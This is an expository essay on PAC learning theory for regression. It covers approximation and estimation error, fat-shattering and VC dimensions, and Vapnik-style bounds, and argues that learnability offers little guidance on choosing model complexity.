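# Why PAC learnability offers little guidance for choosing a model's complexity in regression

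## Regression, overfitting and what a PAC guarantee promises

Regression is the task of predicting a number from other measurements, using a function fitted to past examples. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the example of predicting a baby's birth weight from ultrasound measurements of the head, abdomen and thigh bone. Whoever fits such a function has to decide how complex it may be, from a straight line or a gentle curve to something with hundreds of adjustable coefficients. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a theory from computer science that Leslie Valiant began in 1984, describes when a learner can count on good predictions from a finite number of examples. It offers rather little guidance on that decision, even though the complexity of the candidate functions is one of its main quantities, and much of the reason lies in the definition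 of PAC learnability.

The data are n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where x stands for the inputs and y for the number to predict, the target. The usual score for a function f on one pair is the squared loss, (y − f(x))². Its average over the pairs that served for the fit is the training error. The person doing the fitting cares about something else, the risk, which is the expected loss on a new pair from the same source:

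R(f) = E[(y − f(x))²]

We can compute the training error, but not the risk unless we know the distribution that produces the pairs. The theory mostly assumes that the pairs are drawn independently from a single distribution and that future pairs will come from it too. Bach (2025) acknowledges in *Introduction to Supervised Learning* that most applications violate this assumption, but still uses it, as nearly everyone does.

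Some risk would remain even with perfect knowledge of the distribution, because two babies with identical ultrasound measurements can have different weights. For a given x, the expected squared loss of predicting z is the variance of y at that x plus the squared distance from z to the mean of y there. The best prediction is therefore the mean, and no prediction can reduce the variance. The average of this variance over x is the noise floor. The excess risk of a function is its risk minus this floor.

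A hypothesis class is the set of functions the learner may choose from, such as all polynomials of degree at most 4. Bach generated 20 points from the parabola x² − 1/2, with inputs drawn uniformly at random from −1 to 1 and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1/4. He then fitted polynomials of every degree from 0 to 14. The training error fell with each added degree, and it could not have risen because each class contains the one before it. The error on fresh data fell at first and then rose.

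At the low end the fits were bad because a straight line cannot follow a parabola. The best line in this problem has an excess risk of about 0.089, which is more than the noise floor of 0.0625. This is underfitting, where the class is too simple and both training error and risk are high. A polynomial of degree 14 has 15 coefficients to fit 20 points, and most of them end up fitting the noise. This is overfitting, where the training error is low but the risk is high.

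Whether a class overfits depends on how much data there is. In *Learning theory from first principles*, an earlier set of notes for the same course, Bach (2020) kept the class fixed at degree 5 and varied the number of points. With 10 points, the training error was 0.02 and the test error 0.23. With 18 points, they were 0.05 and 0.08, and with 1,000 points both were 0.06, which is about the noise floor.

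Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, uses an analogy to explain why a low training error can mislead. Someone must pick an archer for a competition and lets each candidate shoot once. A poor archer will occasionally hit the bull's-eye. This hardly matters with a handful of candidates, but in a crowd of poor archers, one is likely to get lucky and win the place. The archers represent the functions in the class, and the trial shots represent their predictions on the training data. Seldin adds that the risk depends on how varied the class is rather than simply on how many functions it contains, because similar functions tend to be lucky together.

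The usual remedy is to keep some examples out of the fitting and estimate the risk on those. In his lecture course *Introduction to Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz fits polynomials of degree 2, 3 and 10 to one set of points and picks degree 3 because it has the smallest error on a second set. When data are scarce, analysts use cross-validation. They divide the data into parts, typically 5 or 10, fit the model once for each part with that part left out, and average the errors on the parts left out.

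### Two sources of excess risk

Let f̂ be the function that the learner ends up with, and let h\* be the function in the class H with the smallest risk. The learner does not know h\*. The excess risk then splits into two pieces, neither of which can be negative:

R(f̂) − noise floor = [R(f̂) − R(h\*)] + [R(h\*) − noise floor]

The difference R(h\*) − noise floor is the approximation error. It depends only on the class and the distribution, so more data doesn't change it. Enlarging the class can lower it but not raise it. (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David include the noise floor in this term, so their approximation error is larger by that constant.) The difference R(f̂) − R(h\*) is the estimation error, which comes from choosing a function with limited data. It typically shrinks as n grows and rises as the class grows.

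Choosing a class means trading approximation error against estimation error. In Bach's experiment with 20 points, the straight lines had a large approximation error. The polynomials of degree 14 had none, because the true function was a parabola, which the class includes, but they still predicted badly.

### The guarantee

Valiant (1984), *A Theory of the Learnable*, is about learning yes/no functions of yes/no variables, not regression. Valiant called these functions concepts and studied how a machine could acquire one without being programmed with it. The learner receives positive examples of the concept, drawn from a probability distribution it knows nothing about, and may also ask an oracle whether a given case is an instance. A class of concepts is learnable if some algorithm succeeds for every target in the class and every distribution. To succeed, the algorithm must, with probability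 at least 1 − 1/h, return a function from the class that never answers yes wrongly and misses at most a share 1/h of the positive cases. It must also do so in a number of steps polynomial in h, the size of the target and the number of variables.

One dial, h, controls both how good the answer is and how often the algorithm delivers it. Valiant remarked that two separate parameters would be more precise, and later authors took that up. They also tend to drop the condition on running time and to count errors in both directions. In Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's version, a class H of yes/no functions is PAC learnable if there are a learning algorithm and a sample-size function n(ε, δ) with this property:

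*For every accuracy ε and confidence parameter δ between 0 and 1, every distribution of the inputs, and every labelling that some function in H reproduces exactly, the algorithm, given at least n(ε, δ) examples, returns with probability at least 1 − δ a function whose risk is at most ε.*

Risk here is the probability of a wrong label. "Approximately correct" refers to ε and "probably" to δ. Both tolerances are unavoidable, because a random sample may be unrepresentative, and even a representative one will miss fine details of the distribution. The sample complexity of the class is the smallest n(ε, δ) for which the guarantee holds.

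Valiant illustrated the probabilistic idea with an urn that holds many marbles of S different types. The goal is to draw a sample so that the types missing from it make up less than 1 percent of the urn. Valiant proved that 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough to get the missing share below 1/h, except with probability below 1/h. For ten types and h = 100, that is about 2,900 draws. The formula does not depend on how common each type is. If one type makes up 99.5 percent of the urn, a single draw will very probably be enough, but the formula has to cover the worst urn as well.

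The definition above is the realizable form of PAC learning: the targets follow some function in the class exactly. In regression that is hardly ever true. With noise, the same x can come with two different values of y, and no function fits both. The agnostic form, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David credit to work by David Haussler in 1992, drops the assumption. Examples are now pairs (x, y) from any joint distribution, the loss can be the squared loss, and the algorithm has to achieve, with probability at least 1 − δ,

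R(f̂) ≤ R(h\*) + ε

In the agnostic setting, the learner only has to predict nearly as well as the best function in H, however good or bad that function is. The guarantee bounds the estimation error by ε but does not bound the approximation error.

The definition of PAC learnability first fixes the class H, then ε and δ, which can be as small as anyone likes. Together they determine a sample size before the distribution is chosen, so the same sample size has to work for every distribution. Shalev-Shwartz describes a learner who knows the class and the loss, receives ε and δ, and uses this information to decide how many examples to collect.

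If the sample size could depend on the distribution, the claim would be much weaker. It would guarantee only that the risk eventually gets close to the best possible, at a rate nobody can state in advance. Bach marks this point with a warning sign.

The class of functions has to be chosen first because no PAC guarantee is possible without one. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a "no free lunch" theorem for yes/no labels. For any learning algorithm and any sample size below half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution for which some function makes no errors, but the algorithm, with probability at least 1/7, returns a function that is wrong at least one time in eight. The proof relies on the fact that the algorithm has not seen the labels on half of the inputs, and those labels could be anything. Restricting the class can rule out most of those possibilities.

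Someone with a regression problem encounters the same items in a different order. They already have a data set of a given size, drawn from one unknown distribution, and still have to choose the class.

### Why fitting the data can work at all

Most of the theory studies empirical risk minimization, the rule that picks the function in H with the smallest training error. Least squares is this rule with the squared loss. The example of the archers gives reason to doubt that the rule is ever safe. The usual proof that it can be safe relies on a property called uniform convergence. A class has this property if, for every ε and δ, there is a sample size large enough that, whatever the distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class simultaneously has training error within ε of its risk.

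Write T(f) for the training error of f, and suppose the sample is one where T and R differ by at most ε/2 throughout the class. Let f̂ minimize T. Then

R(f̂) ≤ T(f̂) + ε/2, by uniform convergence at f̂,

T(f̂) + ε/2 ≤ T(h\*) + ε/2, because f̂ has the smallest training error,

T(h\*) + ε/2 ≤ R(h\*) + ε, by uniform convergence at h\*.

Chained together, these give R(f̂) ≤ R(h\*) + ε, which is the agnostic guarantee.

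Most of the difficulty is in the top line. The function h\* does not depend on the sample, so by the ordinary law of large numbers its training error approaches its risk as the sample grows. But f̂ is selected using the sample, so we cannot know in advance which function it will be. The proof therefore requires training error and risk to be close for every candidate, including the one selected.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that every finite class has uniform convergence if the loss stays within a fixed range. For an infinite class, such as all straight lines, uniform convergence depends on how rich the class is. The VC dimension measures the richness of a class of yes/no functions as the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The fat-shattering dimension is its counterpart for real-valued functions.

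The condition on the range of the loss is restrictive in regression, because squared loss has no upper limit. Suppose the class contains only constant predictions, and the target is 0 except in one case in a million, when it is either a huge positive number or a huge negative one, depending on the distribution. A sample of a thousand will almost certainly contain only zeros, yet the best constant can be arbitrarily far from zero. A similar example exists for any sample size, so even the constants are not learnable in the distribution-free sense without some limit on the targets. PAC results for regression therefore usually confine targets and predictions to a fixed interval, or make some other assumption about the tails of the noise.

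### A regression with known answers

The running example is least squares at fixed inputs, where every quantity can be calculated and claims about complexity can be checked numerically. The points x₁, …, xₙ are fixed, only the noise in the targets is random, and risk means the expected squared error on fresh targets at those same points. Bach starts with this setting because it can be analysed with elementary linear algebra. It leaves out the difficulty of predicting at unseen inputs.

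The learner has an ordered list of features φ₁, φ₂, and so on, which are functions of the input. Class number m contains all weighted sums of the first m features. One can think of polynomials of rising degree, or of waves of rising frequency. The features are orthonormal at the given inputs: the average of φⱼ(xᵢ)² over the n points is 1 for each feature, and the average of φⱼ(xᵢ)φₖ(xᵢ) is 0 for any two different ones. The targets are

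yᵢ = θ₁φ₁(xᵢ) + θ₂φ₂(xᵢ) + … + eᵢ

where the eᵢ are independent noise with mean 0 and variance σ². The noise floor is therefore σ². The squared true coefficients are 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on, each a quarter of the one before, so the early features matter most and no feature is quite useless.

The best function in class m has the true values for its m coefficients and lacks all the others. Its excess risk is the sum of the squared coefficients it lacks:

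approximation error = 4⁻ᵐ(1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = (4/3) · 4⁻ᵐ

(With n inputs there is room for only n orthonormal features, so the series really stops there. For n = 100 the part cut off is smaller than 10⁻⁶⁰.)

Because the features are orthonormal, least squares estimates each coefficient separately, as the average of φⱼ(xᵢ)yᵢ over the n points. That average equals θⱼ + zⱼ, where zⱼ is the average of φⱼ(xᵢ)eᵢ and has mean 0 and variance σ²/n. The fitted function is thus off by zⱼ in each coefficient that it estimates and by θⱼ in each coefficient that it leaves out. Its excess risk is the sum of the squares of all these errors. There are m of the zⱼ, each with expected square σ²/n, so

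**expected excess risk = (4/3) · 4⁻ᵐ + σ² · m/n**

The term σ²m/n is the expected estimation error.

The training error comes from the same bookkeeping. Fitting removes the first m coefficients from the data completely, noise included. The residuals still contain θⱼ + zⱼ for every j from m + 1 to n, and their mean square is the sum of those squares. In expectation the θⱼ² add up to the approximation error, and the n − m remaining noise terms contribute σ²/n each:

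**expected training error = (4/3) · 4⁻ᵐ + σ² · (1 − m/n)**

If the approximation error is zero, these reduce to the standard formulas that Bach derives, σ²d/n and σ²(1 − d/n) for d features. Fitting the noise lowers the training error by σ²m/n and raises the risk by the same amount, so on average the training error is 2σ²m/n lower than the risk. Bach describes this gap as the amount of overfitting.

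The restriction to fixed inputs matters when n is small. In Bach's simulations with polynomials of degree 5, the excess risk at fixed inputs followed σ²d/n for every n, but the excess risk at new random inputs followed it only once n was large enough.

With n = 100 and noise variance 1 the formulas give the following.

| Features m | Approximation error | Expected estimation error | Expected excess risk | Expected training error |
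|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.010 | 0.343 | 1.323 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.020 | 0.103 | 1.063 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.030 | 0.051 | 0.991 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.040 | **0.045** | 0.965 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.951 |
| 6 | 0.000 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.940 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.900 |
| 50 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Four features are best. Each added feature raises estimation error by σ²/n = 0.01 and lowers approximation error by its squared coefficient. The fourth squared coefficient is 1/64, or about 0.016, so adding the fourth feature reduces total error. The fifth is 1/256, or about 0.004, so adding the fifth feature increases total error, even though the true function includes it. The best class here is therefore smaller than the true one, and the best m depends on the noise variance.

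Using one feature instead of four multiplies the excess risk by more than seven, whereas using ten instead of four only about doubles it. The training error falls from each row of the table to the next, even past the best class, and would reach zero at m = 100.

All of this assumes that the θⱼ and σ² are known. Beheshti and Shamsi (2023), in *Learnability, Sample Complexity, and Hypothesis Class Complexity for Regression Models*, say that PAC theory often does not address practical problems in regression such as noisy targets and not knowing the right complexity. A person with one data set of 100 points must choose m from the data, without the excess-risk column. She can compute a training error for each m, which varies randomly around the value in the last column, and she can look at the estimated coefficients. If the true coefficients are positive, the fourth is 0.125 and the fifth is 0.0625,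 and each estimate has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the noise is Gaussian, the fifth estimate will be larger than the fourth in about one data set in three.

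## Why learnability does not rank the candidate classes

PAC theory gives each class a measure of complexity, which determines whether the class is learnable. But the classes that people usually compare in regression, such as polynomials of different degrees, are all learnable. Learnability therefore cannot rank them for a person who has 100 points and does not know each class's excess risk.

### Measuring the complexity of a class

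For yes/no functions, the measure is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class shatters, or labels in every possible way. Suppose there is one input x, and each function outputs yes where some line a + bx is positive. These functions can label two points in all four ways. They cannot label three points yes, no, yes from left to right, because a line crosses zero at most once, so the VC dimension is 2. With polynomials of degree at most k instead of lines, the VC dimension is k + 1. Such polynomials can take any values at k + 1 points, so they can give those points any labels. They cannot alternate the labels on k + 2 points, because that requires k + 1 zero crossings and each polynomial has at most k.

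In regression the functions return numbers. The pseudo-dimension, which goes back to David Pollard, sets a threshold at each point and looks only at whether a function passes above or below it. It is the largest number of points for which some choice of thresholds lets the class produce every pattern of above and below. For lines it is again 2. To see why three equally spaced points are too many, note that every line satisfies f(x₁) − 2f(x₂) + f(x₃) = 0. With thresholds r₁, r₂ and r₃, the sum

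(f(x₁) − r₁) − 2(f(x₂) − r₂) + (f(x₃) − r₃)

therefore has the same value for every line. A line that passes above the outer thresholds and below the middle one would make it positive, and a line that does the opposite would make it negative. At least one of the two patterns is therefore impossible. Similar reasoning gives k + 1 for polynomials of degree at most k, which is also their number of coefficients.

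The pseudo-dimension takes no account of how far above or below the thresholds the functions pass. If we divide every function in a class by a million, the pseudo-dimension stays the same, although the predictions now hardly differ. The fat-shattering dimension, which Michael Kearns and Robert Schapire brought into learning theory in 1994, adds a scale γ. It is the largest d for which there are points x₁, …, x_d and thresholds r₁, …, r_d such that, for every pattern of ups and downs, some function f in the class satisfies

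f(xᵢ) ≥ rᵢ + γ/2 at every "up" point, and f(xᵢ) ≤ rᵢ − γ/2 at every "down" point.

The fat-shattering dimension never exceeds the pseudo-dimension, and it never decreases as γ shrinks. Some definitions require a gap of γ on each side of the threshold, which only rescales γ.

The class of lines whose values stay between −1 and 1 for inputs between −1 and 1 has dimension 2 for every γ up to 2. With thresholds of 0 at the two ends of the interval, the four lines that take the values 1 or −1 there produce all the patterns. For γ above 2 the dimension is 0, because two values between −1 and 1 cannot differ by more than 2. Parabolas within the same limits have dimension 3 for γ up to at least 1.6. Parabolas with heights of 1 or −1 at the points −1, 0 and 1 produce all the patterns, but some exceed the limits between those points. The one with heights 1, 1 and −1, for example, rises to 1.25. Multiplying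 all the parabolas by 0.8 brings them within the limits and reduces the gap from 2 to 1.6. For polynomials of degree k, the dimension is at most k + 1 for any γ, and it reaches k + 1 once γ is small enough.

The fat-shattering dimension behaves quite differently for linear functions with bounded weights. Let f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_N x_N, where the input vector x has length at most 1 and the weight vector w has length at most B. Then

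**fat-shattering dimension at scale γ = the smaller of N and 4B²/γ², rounded down**

To shatter d points, take d inputs of length 1 at right angles to one another, with thresholds of 0. The weight vector then needs a component of size γ/2 along each input, so its length is (γ/2)√d, which is within the limit B as long as d ≤ 4B²/γ².

No other choice of points does better. Suppose the class shatters d points, and write a pattern as signs sᵢ, with +1 for up and −1 for down. The weights w that produce the pattern satisfy sᵢ(w·xᵢ − rᵢ) ≥ γ/2 at each point. Adding these up gives

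w·(s₁x₁ + … + s_d x_d) ≥ dγ/2 + (s₁r₁ + … + s_d r_d)

The left side is at most B times the length of s₁x₁ + … + s_d x_d. When we average over all patterns, that length is at most √d and the thresholds on the right cancel. So B√d ≥ dγ/2, which gives d ≤ 4B²/γ². This bound does not depend on the number of inputs N, so the dimension can be small even with a million inputs.

### Which regression classes are learnable

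Blumer et al. (1989) showed in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* that a class of yes/no functions is learnable for all distributions essentially when its VC dimension is finite. For regression, Alon et al. (1997) showed in *Scale-sensitive Dimensions, Uniform Convergence, and Learnability* that a bounded class of real-valued functions is agnostically learnable exactly when its fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale γ > 0.

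Some classes have a finite dimension at coarse scales and an infinite one at fine scales. It took until 2026 to work out exactly what a learner can achieve with them. Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Sensitive Shattering*, work with functions whose values lie in a fixed interval and with the absolute loss |f(x) − y|. They call a class γ-learnable if some learner can get within γ + ε of the risk of the best function in the class, for every ε > 0, with a sample size that does not depend on the distribution. The class has γ-uniform convergence if, in a large enough sample, the average of every function is within γ + ε of its expectation. (Both hold with probability at least 1 − δ, for any δ.) They prove that three statements are equivalent:

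- the class is γ/2-learnable;
- the class has γ-uniform convergence;
- its fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale above γ.

The class of all functions from an infinite set of inputs to the interval from 0 to 0.1 shows where the factor of 2 comes from. It shatters any number of points at scale 0.1 and none at larger scales. Sample averages and expectations both lie between 0 and 0.1, so they never differ by more than 0.1. A learner that always predicts 0.05 is never more than 0.05 away from the best function. No learner can do better in the worst case, because the value at an unseen input could be 0 or 0.1 whatever the data are.

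The hard part of the proof is getting from a finite dimension to uniform convergence. On any n inputs, Aiyer and colleagues replace the infinite class with a finite list of functions, so that every member of the class is within about γ/2 of some function on the list. They first record only whether each function is clearly high, clearly low or in between at each input. If d is the fat-shattering dimension, the patterns of high and low have VC dimension at most d, and a theorem on such partial patterns gives a fairly short list that covers them all. Each pattern on the list narrows the possible values at every input, at first to roughly half the range, and the same step is then repeated within the narrower ranges. The logarithm of the final list's length grows only like d log² n. The chance that a single function's sample average is far from its expected value shrinks exponentially in n, so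 with a large enough sample, the averages are probably accurate for every function on the list.

Earlier proofs lost accuracy. Alon and colleagues needed a scale at least ten times as coarse for uniform convergence, and in 1998 Peter Bartlett and Philip Long reduced the factor to just over 2. (*Prediction, Learning, Uniform Convergence, and Scale-sensitive Dimensions* (Bartlett and Long, 2023) replaces the flawed proof of a different theorem in their 1998 paper and improves the constant.) Long found the right scale for learnability in 2001, with a sample size of order d/ε³ up to logarithmic factors. Aiyer and colleagues reduce this to d/ε². For polynomials of a fixed degree, the dimension is finite at every scale, so the 1997 theorem already showed that they are learnable, and the sharper theorem only improves the sample size.

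The fat-shattering dimension also bounds the size to which a sample can be compressed. A sample compression scheme stores a few of the examples and some extra bits, and reconstructs a function from them alone. For targets and predictions between 0 and 1, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2026) prove in *An Agnostic Sample Compression Scheme for Squared Loss of Near-Linear Size* that about d log³(2/α) examples and bits are enough to reconstruct a function whose training error is within α of the lowest in the class. Here d is the fat-shattering dimension at a scale proportional to α. The result holds however long the sample is and however noisy the targets are.

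Some dependence on α is unavoidable. If all inputs are identical, only constant predictions are possible and the dimension is 1. The best constant is the mean of the targets, and storing a mean more precisely takes more bits, so the total must grow at least like log(1/α). The result is also relative to the class, so a class whose functions all fit badly can still have a very short description of its best fit.

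### When the targets contain no noise

In the realizable setting, where the targets follow some function in the class exactly, a class can be learnable even though its fat-shattering dimension is infinite. Attias, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Learners for Realizable Regression*, give an example that goes back to a 1994 paper by Bartlett, Long and Robert Williamson. Divide the inputs into d regions and describe each function by d bits b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on. In region j, the function has the value

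(3/4)bⱼ + (1/8)(b₀ + b₁/2 + b₂/4 + …)

The first term makes the function high or low in each region independently, so the class shatters d points. The second term is the same in all regions and encodes all the bits. With three regions and the bits 1, 0, 1, the second term equals 0.15625, and the function takes the values 0.90625, 0.15625 and 0.90625. The value 0.15625 in the middle region is enough to determine the entire function. Adding regions raises the dimension without limit, but one example still determines the function.

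This trick works only with exact targets, because a little noise would hide the bits. Bartlett, Long and Williamson showed that the fat-shattering dimension again determines learnability when the targets are noisy. The agnostic theorem is therefore the relevant one for most regression problems.

In the realizable setting, empirical risk minimization can also fail where another learner succeeds. Attias and colleagues use a domain of d points and one function for each subset A of it. The function is 0 outside A and has a constant value above γ on A. This value is different for every subset, so it identifies A. If the true function is 0 everywhere, every target in the sample is 0 and many functions fit the data perfectly. Empirical risk minimization may return the function that is 0 at the points in the sample and above γ at all the others. With 10,000 equally likely points and 60 examples,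 that function is wrong by more than γ on at least 99.4 percent of the domain.

Another minimizer returns the zero function whenever all the targets it has seen are 0. Any other target value identifies the true function exactly. This minimizer needs only (1/ε) ln(1/δ) examples, which is 60 for ε = δ = 0.05, however large the domain is. Both learners have zero training error, so the difference in how many examples they need comes entirely from how they choose among functions that fit equally well.

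Attias and colleagues then keep only the functions whose subset contains half the points, which removes the zero function from the class. A learner that may return functions from outside the class can still predict 0 and do well, but any learner that must return a function from the class needs a number of examples proportional to d.

They therefore use two different dimensions for realizable regression. The graph dimension determines whether every minimizer of the training error succeeds. It is the size of the largest set of points such that, for every subset, some function in the class matches a fixed reference function exactly on that subset and differs from it by more than γ at every other point. In the example it equals d, with the zero function as the reference.

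The one-inclusion-graph dimension determines whether any learner can succeed. It is defined by a task in which the learner is given n inputs with one target hidden and must pick a value for that target from those the class still allows. The dimension is the largest n for which every rule for picking has some function on which it misses by more than γ at over a third of the points, when each point is hidden in turn. Even when this dimension is small, a learner that can access the class only through a program for minimizing training error may fail. *Is Efficient PAC Learning Possible with an Oracle* describes classes where this can happen although the dimension is constant at all scales.

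 The lower bound in that 2024 paper applies to targets without noise.

Combining several fits can reduce the number of examples needed. Høgsgaard, Larsen and Zou (2026), in *The Interplay Between Interpolation and Aggregation in Regression*, fit three functions from the class exactly to independent samples and predict the median of their values at each input. The median can miss by more than γ only where at least two of the three functions do. If the class has graph dimension d, this method needs on the order of d/ε examples to keep the expected probability of such a miss at most ε. For some classes, any learner that returns a single function from the class needs more examples, by a factor of order ln(1/ε).

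But on some learnable classes, no finite combination of this kind does better than trivial performance, even with unlimited data. This holds for the median, the mean and any other rule whose output stays within the range of the combined predictions.

Bounded polynomials of a fixed degree are not among these awkward classes. Their fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale, which gives uniform convergence, so every minimizer of the training error succeeds with enough data. The theory thus supports using least squares within each degree, but it does not show which degree to choose.

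### What the answer means for choosing a class

Polynomials of any fixed degree are learnable if their values are limited to the interval from −1 to 1, so degree 2 and degree 20 are both learnable. In the running example, the classes with four and fifty features are also both learnable once we limit the size of the coefficients. Yet with 100 points and noise variance 1, the expected excess risk is 0.045 for four features and 0.5 for fifty.

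Ranking the classes by their dimensions instead would not tell her at which degree to stop. At fine scales, the dimension is 3 for degree 2 and 21 for degree 20, and the larger class needs more data in the worst case. But a class that contains another can never have a smaller dimension, so ranking nested classes by dimension only reproduces the order in which she listed them.

The class of all polynomials, which would avoid the choice of a degree, is not learnable. A polynomial of high enough degree can come close to any continuous curve, so within the same limits the class shatters any number of points at every scale below 2. By the theorem of Aiyer and colleagues, no learner can then guarantee an expected absolute error less than 1 above that of the best polynomial, and always predicting 0 guarantees at most 1 above it without any data.

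A weaker property, nonuniform learnability, is still possible. It lets the sample size depend on the function h that the learner must compete with. For every ε, δ and h, some number of examples n(ε, δ, h) is enough to give R(f̂) ≤ R(h) + ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution. *Understanding Machine Learning* shows that a class is nonuniformly learnable whenever it is a countable union of classes with uniform convergence. Bounded polynomials of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on form such a union. NTUA's lecture slides *Nonuniform Learnability* (2018) use the binary classification version of this example to show that nonuniform learnability is strictly weaker than agnostic PAC learnability.

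The learner behind this result is structural risk minimization, which adds a penalty for complexity to the training error. Pour and Ben-David (2025) explain in *A Novel Data-Dependent Learning Paradigm for Large Hypothesis Classes* that the guarantee for a predictor h depends on the complexity of the first class in the sequence that contains h and on that class's place in the sequence. A person with 100 points can therefore have a useful guarantee of predicting nearly as well as the best parabola, but no useful guarantee of predicting nearly as well as the best polynomial of degree 20. Whether this matters depends on which of the two predicts better, which she doesn't know. The LessWrong post *Understanding Machine Learning III* explains that if the best predictor has a low degree, the learner predicts about as well as it does fairly quickly, and the bound for the whole class is pessimistic.

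None of these guarantees limits the approximation error. The class that contains only the function 0 has dimension 0, needs no data, and has zero estimation error, so no class is easier to learn. But in the running example its excess risk is the sum of all the squared coefficients, 4/3, which is almost thirty times the excess risk with four features.

The dimensions also don't depend on where the inputs fall. In a drug trial with only five different doses, polynomials of degree 4 and of degree 20 can produce the same predictions at those doses, because a polynomial of degree 4 can take any five values there. Their pseudo-dimensions are still 5 and 21. Pour and Ben-David raise this problem for yes/no functions, where a class can even have infinite VC dimension while its complexity on the samples that actually occur stays finite.

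### Parameter count and weight size

Complexity can be measured by the number of parameters, which for polynomials equals the pseudo-dimension, or by the size of the weights, as the formula for linear functions with bounded weights suggests. These measures can rank the same models differently. For example, when input vectors have length at most 1, a linear model with 1,000 inputs and weight vectors of length up to 1 is more complex by parameter count than one with 20 inputs and weight vectors of length up to 10, but less complex by weight size.

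| Model | Parameters | Limit on weights | Dimension at γ = 1 | At γ = 0.5 | At γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few inputs, large weights | 20 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Many inputs, small weights | 1,000 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 400 |

The first model is fifty times simpler by parameter count, but the second is simpler by weight size. The fat-shattering dimension ranks them the same way as weight size at coarse scales and the same way as parameter count at fine ones, with the order switching at a γ of about 0.45. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of scale, and the definition of learnability does not single one out, because it requires a finite dimension at every scale. The limit on the weights also depends on the units of the inputs. Recording a length in centimetres instead of metres makes the numbers a hundred times larger and the corresponding weight a hundred times smaller, without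 changing any prediction.

Neither order determines which model will predict better. The first model may have almost no approximation error if the target depends strongly on a few known inputs, but the second may be much better if the target depends weakly on hundreds of inputs. Weight size matters especially for models with more parameters than data points, where learning would seem hopeless judging by parameter count alone.

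### What learnability theory was built to do

PAC theory does answer the question it was designed for. Valiant asked which classes a machine can learn at all, and Blumer and colleagues answered this for yes/no functions with a single number, the VC dimension. A class with finite VC dimension can be learned under every distribution, while no algorithm can learn a class with infinite VC dimension without further assumptions.

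The dimensions also bound the sample size needed in the worst case. For realizable regression, Attias and colleagues prove that every learner needs a number of examples at least proportional to the one-inclusion-graph dimension at scale 2γ. They also construct a learner that needs few more examples than the dimension at scale γ, apart from logarithmic factors and a term for the confidence level. Parameter counts could not give both bounds for all classes.

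A class with few parameters can still fail to be learnable. The functions sin(ax) have one parameter, a, while straight lines have two, an intercept and a slope. But if a can be arbitrarily large, the curve can oscillate fast enough to pass close to any pattern of 1 and −1 at any number of suitably chosen points. The class therefore has infinite fat-shattering dimension at every scale below 2, so it is not agnostically learnable. This gives a sound reason not to put it ahead of straight lines, as a ranking by number of parameters would.

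## What the sample-size formulas say about a data set in hand

For a class with finite dimension, PAC theory supplies a formula for the number of examples that secures a given accuracy. A person who already has 100 points can use the formula in reverse, entering n and solving for the accuracy. Vladimir Vapnik derived a standard version, which Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1997), in *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods*, quote for classes of yes/no functions. If the class has VC dimension d, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in it satisfies

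**|risk − training error| < 2 √( [d(ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(9/δ)] / n )**

The loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so risk and training error both lie between 0 and 1. The formula requires n to be larger than d. It holds for every distribution of the inputs, even when noise makes some labels wrong.

### Where the terms come from

If a single function is chosen before anyone has seen the data, its training error is an average of n independent losses between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality for such averages implies that this error is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the function's risk with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.14.

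As with the archers, a learner who chooses among M functions needs this to hold for all of them. Seldin describes δ as a confidence budget that the functions share. If each function fails with probability at most δ/M, the probability that any fails is at most δ. This step, the union bound, turns ln(2/δ) into ln(2M/δ). With 100 points, the gap grows from 0.14 for one function to 0.23 for a thousand and 0.30 for a million.

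For an infinite class, M is infinite and the union bound fails. But functions that label a finite sample identically can't be told apart on it. The proof in Seldin's book compares each function's errors on the sample with its errors on an imagined second sample of n examples, called a ghost sample. Only the labels on those 2n points matter, so the number of ways the class can label 2n points replaces M. For a class of VC dimension d, this number is at most (2en/d)^d, where e ≈ 2.718. Its logarithm is d(ln(2n/d) + 1), which is the complexity term in Vapnik's formula. For d = 5 and n = 100, the limit is about 15 billion labellings, out of about 10⁶⁰ possible labellings of 200 points.

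The other term, ln(9/δ), increases the bound only slightly as the required confidence, 1 − δ, rises. For d = 5 and n = 100, reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the bound from 1.07 to 1.14.

### The bound at 100 points

The table compares Vapnik's bound for d = 5 and δ = 0.05 with the average estimation error in the running example, which is 5/n for five features and noise variance 1.

| Examples n | Bound on the gap | Average estimation error in the running example |
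|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.07 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.0005 |
| 101,000 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |

With 100 examples, the bound on the gap between training error and risk is vacuous, since both lie between 0 and 1 and can never differ by more than 1. With 1,000 examples, it still allows a risk of 0.5 when the training error is 0.1. The bound on the estimation error is twice as large because its proof uses the gap twice, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 450,000 examples.

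The bound covers the worst case, at 95 percent confidence, for a loss of the kind used in classification. The figure from the running example is an average over data sets for one problem with squared loss. The ratio between the two columns therefore reflects these differences as well as how far off the bound is.

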